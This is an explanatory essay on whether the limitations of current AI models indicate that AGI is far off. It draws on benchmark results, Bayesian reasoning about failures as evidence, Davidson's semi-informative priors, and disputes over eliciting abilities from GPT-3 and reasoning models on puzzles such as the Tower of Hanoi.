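# Fire alarms and capability milestones: do the limits of current AI show that AGI is far away?

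## AGI, milestones and fire alarms: the terms and the state of AI in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across roughly the whole range of mental work. No instrument measures how far away it is, so people tend to judge by what current AI gets wrong. They reason that if the best systems still fail at something an ordinary adult can do, AGI must be decades off. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on the foundation's puzzle games, which people solve without instructions. The foundation took the gap as proof that AGI had not arrived. By mid-November, it listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%.

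In the spring, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which came with data on 458 human players, said, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Nothing that happened later in the year refutes that. Saying that AGI was far away would have been a much stronger claim, but the two are easy to confuse because AI scores stuck below 1% make AGI sound decades away. After GPT-6 Astra beat the games in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI.

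### What people mean by AGI

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd traces the term "AGI" to around 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel introduced it as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs. According to figures Todd cites, only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference and about 10% of the public knew what the letters stand for.

Most definitions of AGI set the threshold at human level. Todd sets it there because an AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool, while one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the labour force. This leaves open which people and tasks to use for the comparison, and what the people may use. A reader of Todd's essay objected that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time allowed, since a mathematician with a pencil (let alone with algebra software) is far more capable than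 one without.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern clinical IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10 points, and AGI means scoring all 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another, so a system with perfect marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether an ability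 counts if the model shows it only when someone prompts it.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which Todd takes to mean that you would rather hire the AI for almost any job. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead compare AI with skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and use "competent AGI" for the 50th percentile of those people and "expert AGI" for the 90th. The Remote Labor Index is probably the most direct measure of AGI in OpenAI's sense. It is the share of real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional did. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for the best agent, up from 2.5% at the benchmark's release. That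 agent ran on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter definition, which requires unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes plumbing and surgery, and a system that matches people's performance can still fail on cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run at the puzzle games cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, by ARC Prize's figures. The human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses, although that average includes the games they failed to finish.

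The ARC Prize foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by François Chollet, one of the foundation's founders, who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills rather than by how well it performs any particular task. This is why the games come without instructions and why the score depends on how many moves a player needs.

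GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how far these definitions can diverge. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave it 11 real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Astra averaged 65% when marked by the standard they expect of human colleagues. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could "not yet" take over the group's work.

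Astra is past the human level on a test of learning but falls short of it on a test of knowledge work. Neither test settles whether Astra meets the definition of AGI behind it. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, as ARC Prize says, and Epoch is one small employer with its own standards. Two people who agreed on all these numbers could also disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Even within technical work, the model is uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index.

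This made it hard to check the statements of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who both said that September that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither had given a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It also raised the problem of what counts as one system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. On 10 September, AGI Society described the proof as still subject to independent scrutiny. Even if the proof holds, it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

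### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

The leading public models at the start of December are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. By Mantell and Stewart's account, the best models went within six months from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes how one prompt to Fable 5.2 produced six working games for a tiny USB keyboard for which he could find no public instructions. Another prompt produced a business plan, with sample issues of a newsletter drawn from the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this from a team of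 MBA students, but he doubts that the model could have run the business by itself. The models' weaknesses have become harder to describe, because simple errors no longer account for most of them. When Mollick had Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, he found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version of the website was joyless and the next was childish, and the model missed both problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, under a definition that leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

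### Distance and warning

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. A single year is a poor way to give one, since nearly everyone who has thought about the matter is unsure, and a spread of probabilities is better. Todd, for example, puts about 25% on AI that can automate AI research arriving before 2029, which leaves 75% for later or never. (That is a narrower target than AGI, though Todd thinks it could lead there quickly.)

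A limitation is a task that even the best current AI fails at. On 5 November 2026, ARC Prize recorded that Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on the puzzle games. Astra had almost completed them two months earlier. Anyone who tried only Inkling 2 Small would have wrongly concluded that the games were still a limitation of AI.

A milestone is a task or test score whose achievement people take as a sign of progress towards AGI. Often it is a former limitation. The puzzle games, for example, were a limitation in March and a milestone in September. A milestone's lead time is the time between its achievement and the arrival of AGI. Nobody can tell how long the lead time is when the milestone is reached, because a test passed one year before AGI is reported the same way as a test passed thirty years before it.

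How much should a limitation of current AI change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive? And will any sign make it clear to everyone that AGI is near while there is still time to act?

The first is about the inference from limitation, the step from "AI cannot do this today" to "AGI is far away". This inference can be good, but someone who concluded in March from a score below 1% that AGI was far away would have lacked a reason to expect the score to climb slowly.

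The second question is about groups, because it isn't enough for many people to be privately worried. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten colleagues may each notice that a project is failing and still keep working on it. Once the manager admits it in a meeting, each of them also knows that the other nine know, and it becomes much easier to stop. Before the meeting, they were in a state of pluralistic ignorance if each was hiding concern and took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. A familiar example is a lecture that no student understands but where nobody raises a hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no signal that would make it common knowledge that acting on the danger is socially acceptable.

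The two questions meet in the common attitude that "I'll take AGI seriously when AI can do X." Someone who concludes from AI's current limitations that AGI is far away is in effect waiting for AI to overcome them, and so is using them as an alarm, whether or not they think of it that way. For this to work, AI has to overcome the chosen limitation early enough to leave time to act, and the person then has to treat that as the signal they said it would be instead of picking a new limitation. Where acting alone achieves little, as with laws or an agreement between companies, other people also have to interpret the event the same way, so a person could judge every limitation correctly and still be unable to achieve much.

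ARC-AGI-3 is a fair example of the difficulty. The foundation's paper calls the gap between AI and human intelligence a moving target "definitionally", and after Astra's result ARC Prize was already considering what the next benchmarks should test, which is a benchmark maker's job. But anyone who had been waiting for AI to beat this test saw it happen in September 2026, and within days Huang said that AGI had arrived, while ARC Prize said that it would make no such claim.

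## How much a failure says about the distance to AGI

Anyone who says "AI can't do this, so AGI must be far away" is relying on three premises, usually without stating more than the first. For some task X, they are:

1. The best current AI really cannot do X.
2. AGI needs X, or will come only after X.
3. X will take a long time to achieve.

If all three are true, AGI is far away, because it can't arrive before something it requires. If any of them is false, this argument gives no reason to think AGI is far away, though it still may be.

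Suppose an accountant asks a model to check a tax return, and the model misses an obvious mistake. The accountant decides that AI can't check tax returns. In fact the scan left out the second page, and the model finds the mistake at once when it gets the whole document. However much AGI needs this skill, and however long it might have taken to develop, there was no limitation to reason from. (Researchers use the word elicitation for the work of getting a model to show what it can do.)

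Suppose that no AI can identify a wine by its smell, and that a good enough artificial nose is forty years away. If AGI means matching people at mental work, it could still arrive next year. A task can also take a long time for reasons that have little to do with ability. If the test is to show ten years of profits from a company, an AGI built tomorrow couldn't pass until the late 2030s.

Or suppose that a model forgets every customer overnight, and that everyone agrees AGI needs a lasting memory. An engineer already has a fix that works and plans to release it in the spring. The model lacks an ability that AGI requires, but that ability is only a few months away.

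The argument depends most on the premise about time, which people seldom argue for. That premise is itself a forecast, about X instead of AGI, and watching a model fail doesn't show how long X will take. Doubts about the premises also add up, so someone who is 80% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 51% sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). AGI could still be far away for some reason unconnected with X, so these doubts aren't a reason to think it is near.

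### Failure as evidence

Most people who point to a failure probably mean that it makes a distant AGI more likely, not that it proves AGI is far away. This weaker claim is often true. How much more likely depends on how probable the failure was if AGI is far away, compared with how probable it was if AGI is near, and this comparison is easy to skip.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, turns the comparison into a number. It is simplest with odds:

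odds of "far" after the failure = odds of "far" before it × (chance of the failure if AGI is far ÷ chance of the failure if AGI is near)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the failure should not change the odds, and a ratio of 10 means it should multiply them by ten.

For simplicity, suppose AGI will arrive in either 5 or 30 years, and someone considers the two equally likely, so their odds are 1 to 1. The best AI then fails at X.

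If AI would master X only just before AGI, we should expect it to fail at X today whether AGI is near or far. If AGI is 5 years away, AI would probably still fail at X, say with probability 0.8. If AGI is 30 years away, it would almost certainly fail, say with probability 0.98. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, so the failure raises the probability of the later date from 50% to about 55%.

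If AI would usually master X a decade before AGI, the same failure is much stronger evidence that AGI is far away. If AGI is 5 years away, AI should have mastered X about five years ago, so the chance that it still fails today might be only 0.1. If AGI is 30 years away, we wouldn't expect AI to master X for another twenty years, and the chance that it fails today might be 0.8. The failure is then eight times as likely if AGI is 30 years away, so someone who gave the two dates equal odds should now put about 89% on the later one.

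These probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Failures are informative mainly at early milestones. Yet people who argue that AGI is far away tend to point to the most impressive tasks, such as running a company or making a great scientific discovery, which we would expect AI to fail at until AGI is close.

Success at a late milestone would be much stronger evidence than failure. On the numbers above, the chance that AI would have mastered the late task by now is 20% if AGI is near and 2% if it is far, so seeing it succeed would raise belief in the near date from 50% to about 91%. But success is unlikely in either case, so we will usually learn very little from watching a late milestone.

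Many failures that are each weak evidence can together make a strong case, but only if each adds new information. Ten failures at late milestones, each with a ratio of about 1.2, would together multiply the odds by 7.6, nearly as much as the one failure at an early milestone. But if all ten tests need the same kind of memory, and the model lacks it, the failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

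Nobody has seen AGI arrive before, so people have to judge whether a milestone is early or late by what the task demands. The models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees failed at what looks like a fairly late milestone, since an AI that could do all of a research group's work would already satisfy some definitions of AGI. Someone who expected AGI in five years could have predicted that result as confidently as someone who expected it in thirty. As AI masters the easier tasks, more of the remaining failures will probably be at late milestones. But if the best AI still couldn't do something that seemed sure to come ten years before AGI, that would be a good reason to expect a long wait.

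A standard reply to this is that absence of evidence is still evidence of absence, even if it is weak. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay applied this argument to secret laboratories. The reader granted that it was technically true that a strong AI might already exist somewhere without any sign of it in the published research, but said it was "not probabilistic enough" to leave the matter there.

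The reply is correct. If success at X would make AGI seem nearer, failure at X has to make it seem further away, or the person's beliefs are inconsistent. In the first example above, 55% is more than 50%. But the reply gives only the direction of the change, and the dispute is nearly always about its size. How much we can infer from an empty railway platform depends on when passengers usually arrive. If they usually gather twenty minutes early, the train is unlikely to come in the next five. If they usually arrive at the last moment, the empty platform shows little except that the train isn't there yet. In the same way, a failure that proves AGI isn't here yet may be very poor evidence about whether it will arrive in the next five years.

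### One missing breakthrough or five

Nobody knows how many discoveries separate current AI from AGI, and the number matters far more than any single failure.

Suppose that only one breakthrough is missing, and that such breakthroughs arrive at random, once every two years on average. The expected wait is then two years, no matter how long people have already waited, because in this model a year without a breakthrough doesn't bring the next one any closer. The chance of AGI within two years is about 63%.

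Now suppose that five breakthroughs are missing, that each one has to come before work on the next can succeed, and that they arrive at the same rate as before. The expected wait is ten years. The chance of finishing within two years is about 0.4%, because five breakthroughs would have to happen in a period that produces one on average.

AI fails at X whether one thing is missing or five, so the likelihood ratio between the two cases is exactly 1. The failure shows that at least one thing is missing, but not how many. Someone who considered one and five equally likely before the test should still consider them equally likely after it. That person's average wait for AGI is six years, but their chance of AGI within two years is about 32%.

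Waiting is more informative than testing. The chance of two years passing without AGI is 99.6% if five breakthroughs are missing and 37% if only one is. Two years without AGI should therefore raise the probability that five are missing from 50% to about 73%. Seeing one of the breakthroughs happen without AGI following would be more informative still, since it would rule out the possibility that only one was missing.

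If AGI is a single breakthrough away, even a careful forecaster will overestimate the time left just before the breakthrough arrives. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained why with a twenty-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty rolls, and just before the roll that produces the 1, you should still expect to need twenty more. You know in advance that your estimate will be far too long at that moment, but you can't correct for this because you don't know when that moment will be.

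So a forecaster who says "two years" just before the breakthrough, or every year for a decade, has not made a mistake. A sensible estimate of a long wait also doesn't rule out a short one. With the die, the next roll has a 5% chance of being the last, whatever the estimate of the number remaining.

The comparison is limited because you can count the sides of a die, but with AGI, nobody knows whether the die has twenty sides or two thousand. If you rolled a hidden die sixty times without getting a 1, you would begin to suspect that it had many sides.

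### What decades without AGI add

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how strong that suspicion should be. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, and defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and learned each year only how much effort and computing power the field was using and that it hadn't yet built AGI.

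The traditional answer to this sort of question is a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, and you know nothing else about it, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at 1 in *n* + 2. After 64 years without AGI, that gives a 1 in 66 chance for the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, and nobody should believe that about a very ambitious research project.

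His own version lets the person choose the chance of success in the first year. If that is 1 in *N*, then with his usual settings the chance after *n* failed years is 1 in *N* + *n*. The effect of 64 failed years depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Yearly chance after 64 failed years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% |
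| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

The failure to build AGI so far should change a wild optimist's mind almost completely, but it barely affects someone who gave AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance in the first year, since they never expected it by now. Davidson's preferred starting value is 1 in 300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of the field's start. With that value, more than six decades of failure cut the yearly chance by less than a fifth. Counting each failed year double, which Davidson also finds plausible, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

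He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far can't justify a very low probability of AGI by 2036. That failure might bring someone's estimate below 5%. An estimate of 1% has to come mainly from a belief that someone could have held in 1956, before any failures, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be reasonable, but anyone who holds it should defend it directly instead of citing the decades without AGI.

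The failures do count against people who were confident that AGI would come early. Davidson illustrates this with a red button that makes a popping sound with a chance of either 80% or 1% on each press, depending on an earlier coin toss. If you press once and hear nothing, you should be about 83% confident that you have the quieter button, and your estimated chance of a pop on the next press should fall from 40.5% to about 14%. He applies the same reasoning to three views of AGI that start out equally likely, with first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020 their weights are about 7%, 36% and 56%. The failures count heavily against the most optimistic view, but they do much less to distinguish between the views that AGI would take about a century and about a millennium.

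Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because far more people and computers are devoted to AI now than in 1956. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% when he counted growth in research effort instead, and to about 15% when he counted growth in computing power. He then combined all three approaches, allowing a 10% chance at the outset that AGI is impossible, and got 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that this 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, partly because five more years would have passed without success and partly because fewer would remain before 2036. AGI as he defined it didn't arrive by 2025, so the lower figure applies now if his assumptions about research and computing still hold.

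AGI probably requires many discoveries rather than one, so Davidson also tested a version of the model in which it needs several steps in sequence. In that version, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, it is within a factor of two of the chance in the single-step version, provided that both versions give AGI the same chance of arriving in the first hundred years. The results are close because neither version assumes anything about how many steps are left, and after fifty years there might be only one.

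The estimates fall sharply once Davidson assumes a number of missing parts. Suppose that researchers have been failing at each missing part since 1956, and that Laplace's rule applies to each part separately. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% with one part missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. So a sceptic who could show that three separate parts were missing would have a much better argument than one who pointed to the whole record of failure since 1956. But they would have to show that the three really are separate, because the calculation assumes that progress on one part is no guide to the difficulty of another. Davidson notes that this assumption is extreme. If AGI had needed a thousand parts and researchers had already achieved 997 of them, the last three would look just as hard as if they had achieved none.

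A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the report, argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and called the result "useless". This is a serious objection to the 8%. Davidson says that the first-year chance matters more than any other input and that his arguments for it are fairly weak. They rest on comparisons such as how often ambitious scientific fields reach their goals and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures (about 1 in 170 a year). The objection is weaker against his conclusion about failure, because he reached that by trying many starting values and finding that the record of failure so far changes most of them only a little.

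A comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's shorter introduction to the work, argues for earlier dates. The number of people who think about AGI timelines has been growing fast. If it grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever consider the question will do so within the last doubling, so anyone considering it now should suspect that AGI is close. But a researcher in 1970 could have made the same argument and been wrong. A defender can answer that most of the people who ever use the argument will be right, though philosophers of probability have long disputed whether that gives any one of them reason to trust it.

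In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky made a broader complaint, accusing Open Philanthropy of letting bad timelines determine its funding. His main target was a different report, by Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for AGI about thirty years away. He thought it would have been better to say "I don't know" than to build a number on false premises. One respondent correctly recalled that Davidson's priors implied significantly longer timelines than Cotra's. Davidson's central estimate gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. Another respondent disputed that long timelines had determined the funding, and cited a 2016 statement by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky that a greater than 10% chance of AGI before 2036 was important to the priority he gave AI risk. On that view, even someone who thinks AGI is probably far away can have good reason to prepare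 for it.

The biggest weakness today is that Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI can do. The person in isolation since 1956 would give the same estimate for 2036 whether the best AI of 2026 could barely play draughts or had solved open problems in theoretical physics. In 2021, Davidson expected this omission to make his near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. He offered the result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and five years later there is much more evidence to use.

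## Whether the failure is real and whether the ability is needed

Most of the evidence Davidson left out consists of reports that an AI did some task or failed at it. A failure is a reason to think AGI is far away only if the AI really lacks the ability and AGI needs it.

### Four meanings of "AI can't do X"

People use this sentence for at least four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **This attempt failed.** One transcript is enough. It covers only that model, that wording and that harness, meaning the software that gives a model its memory, tools and way of acting.
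- **The model succeeds sometimes but isn't reliable.** Somebody has to repeat the task many times and count.
- **No current model can do it.** Somebody has to try the best models, with the tools and computing time they would have in practice, and check that the task is possible at all.
- **No system of this design will ever do it.** No number of failures can establish this. It takes a proof, or a well-supported theory of why the design falls short, and it has to cover the whole system that people would use.

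People often claim more than their evidence supports. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. But the failures of today's networks count against the underlying design only if there is reason to think that more training, more computing power or better tools won't fix them.

Even a model that fails repeatedly at a task may have some ability to do it. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 7% chance of failing 25 times in a row. That success rate may also be useful if a program can check the answers, since fifty attempts would produce at least one correct answer 99.5% of the time. If nobody can check the answers, the same model is close to useless.

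Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If a model solves a new kind of problem, it has the ability to do so, unless it was lucky or had seen the answer in training. A failure shows only that the model didn't solve the problem with one particular setup, and another might work. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on whether the harness preserved its reasoning.

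This can turn into an excuse, because someone can always say that a better prompt would have worked. A failure can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only if people tried hard enough that they would probably have brought it out. Suppose you start at 50% that a model can do X. If a quick prompt would reveal the ability only 20% of the time, a failure should lower your estimate to about 44%. If a month of work by skilled people would reveal it 80% of the time, their failure should lower it to about 17%.

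### GPT-3 and its prompts

OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 made elicitation a subject of public dispute. OpenAI had trained the model to continue text rather than to answer questions, so its answer depended on what kind of text the question seemed to belong to. In *GPT-3*, Gwern Branwen collected experiments with the model and proposed the rule that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

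Sampling means that the model picks each next word partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. A comment under *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* explained how this can make a model seem unable to do something it can do. If the most likely continuation is wrong, the model will give the same wrong answer every time at temperature zero, even if it would nearly always be right when allowed to generate several answers and rank them.

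Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the best-known set of failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reported 157 tests from August 2020. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran the tests, nearly all at two settings. They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game built on GPT-3, and dropped those that the game answered sensibly, without recording how many. Gwern was scathing about this. Marcus and Davis had said openly that the sample wasn't representative. It shows that GPT-3 made strange mistakes, but not how often it made them or whether another prompt would have prevented them.

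*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* took questions that Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's failures and put them to GPT-3, in a prompt that described a conversation with Stephen Hawking, "a very smart man" who answers correctly. GPT-3 answered them well. The model and the prompt had both changed, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, but the old failures had not lasted. Some of the failures found in 2020 were more persistent. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) repeated the 2020 tests on a later version and found fewer bizarre answers, though it still made errors, which were subtler.

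A later exchange shows why a better prompt doesn't always settle whether a failure is real. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsense questions and got confident nonsense back. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* blamed the prompt, comparing GPT-3 to a student who assumes that the teacher must want some answer, and tried a prompt that let the model reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Davis then tested a prompt of this kind and found that GPT-3 also said "yo be real" to some meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to many easy ones. So Hofstadter's test had missed some ability to recognise nonsense, but that ability was unreliable.

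### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a group at Apple made a much more careful case. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size the researchers could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi**: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
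- **Checker Jumping**: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a row with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**: take *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern in as few moves as possible.

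The models had to list every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the list. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On every puzzle, every model's accuracy was close to zero beyond some size. In River Crossing, most failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

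Marcus noted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students solve it routinely. If a billion-dollar system can't, he wrote, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "seem truly remote".

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later admission that he had intended "obvious satire". The paper's arguments have to be judged on their merits, and they vary in quality.

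One criticism is plainly right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. They dropped those cases in a revised version of their paper. They also pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room. At about ten tokens (pieces of words) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. The revised paper drops the sizes above 12. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that the models were choosing to stop, and cited one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves but not an illegal move,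 and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another run of the Hanoi test, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, in which no answer was cut short.

Lawsen's most interesting test was to ask for a program instead of a list. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. He ran only a few trials. The test shows that the models could produce the method when they couldn't carry it out move by move, but they may not have worked it out for themselves, since programs for this puzzle are common on the web.

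A small, constant error rate explains some of the sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time, and with ten disks about once in 30,000 tries. This doesn't explain all of the collapse, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten.

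Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the two main objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often getting stuck in loops. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model could handle 100 pairs with a boat for four. That version is easy because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, over and over. The model often failed the harder versions, which had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Still, the 100-pair puzzle took nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so length alone can't explain the failure at Hanoi.

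In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without a mistake. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to produce only the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the researchers kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and they threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted.

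If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

If one move in a thousand is wrong, a single run through the puzzle would contain about a thousand mistakes. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%.

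The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but in Checker Jumping they aren't. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that models were nearly always right on most steps of that puzzle but wrong more than half the time on a few, where voting reinforces the error. GPT-5.2 with voting failed every run with 15 checkers of each colour but succeeded in 96% of runs with 16, so testing only up to 15 would have suggested a false ceiling. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves ahead, which raised its success rate at 15 from 0% to 100%. The hard steps also differed from model to model, which suggests that they don't reflect a limit of the task.

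In both experiments, people supplied the strategy, so the results are about carrying out a plan rather than finding one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) provides some evidence on finding one. It reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at block-stacking problems, which are closely related to Apple's fourth puzzle, and still did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle.

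The Apple group found a real weakness. The models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by themselves, and token limits don't fully explain why. But the group had no evidence that the design could never do better, and the later experiments make such a permanent limit look unlikely.

### What proofs about transformers rule out

A mathematical proof could show that a design will never do something. Such proofs exist for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer produces text one token at a time, and for each token it passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once. A longer problem therefore gets more parallel computation for each token, but no more sequential steps.

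If a ball is hidden under one of five cups and you're given a long list of swaps, you can track the ball by following the swaps one by one. A transformer that has to answer immediately must work out the result from the whole list in a fixed number of steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input can't, in a single pass, solve any problem outside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Complexity theorists generally believe that the five-cup problem is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that such a transformer can't solve it in a single pass depends partly on a conjecture.

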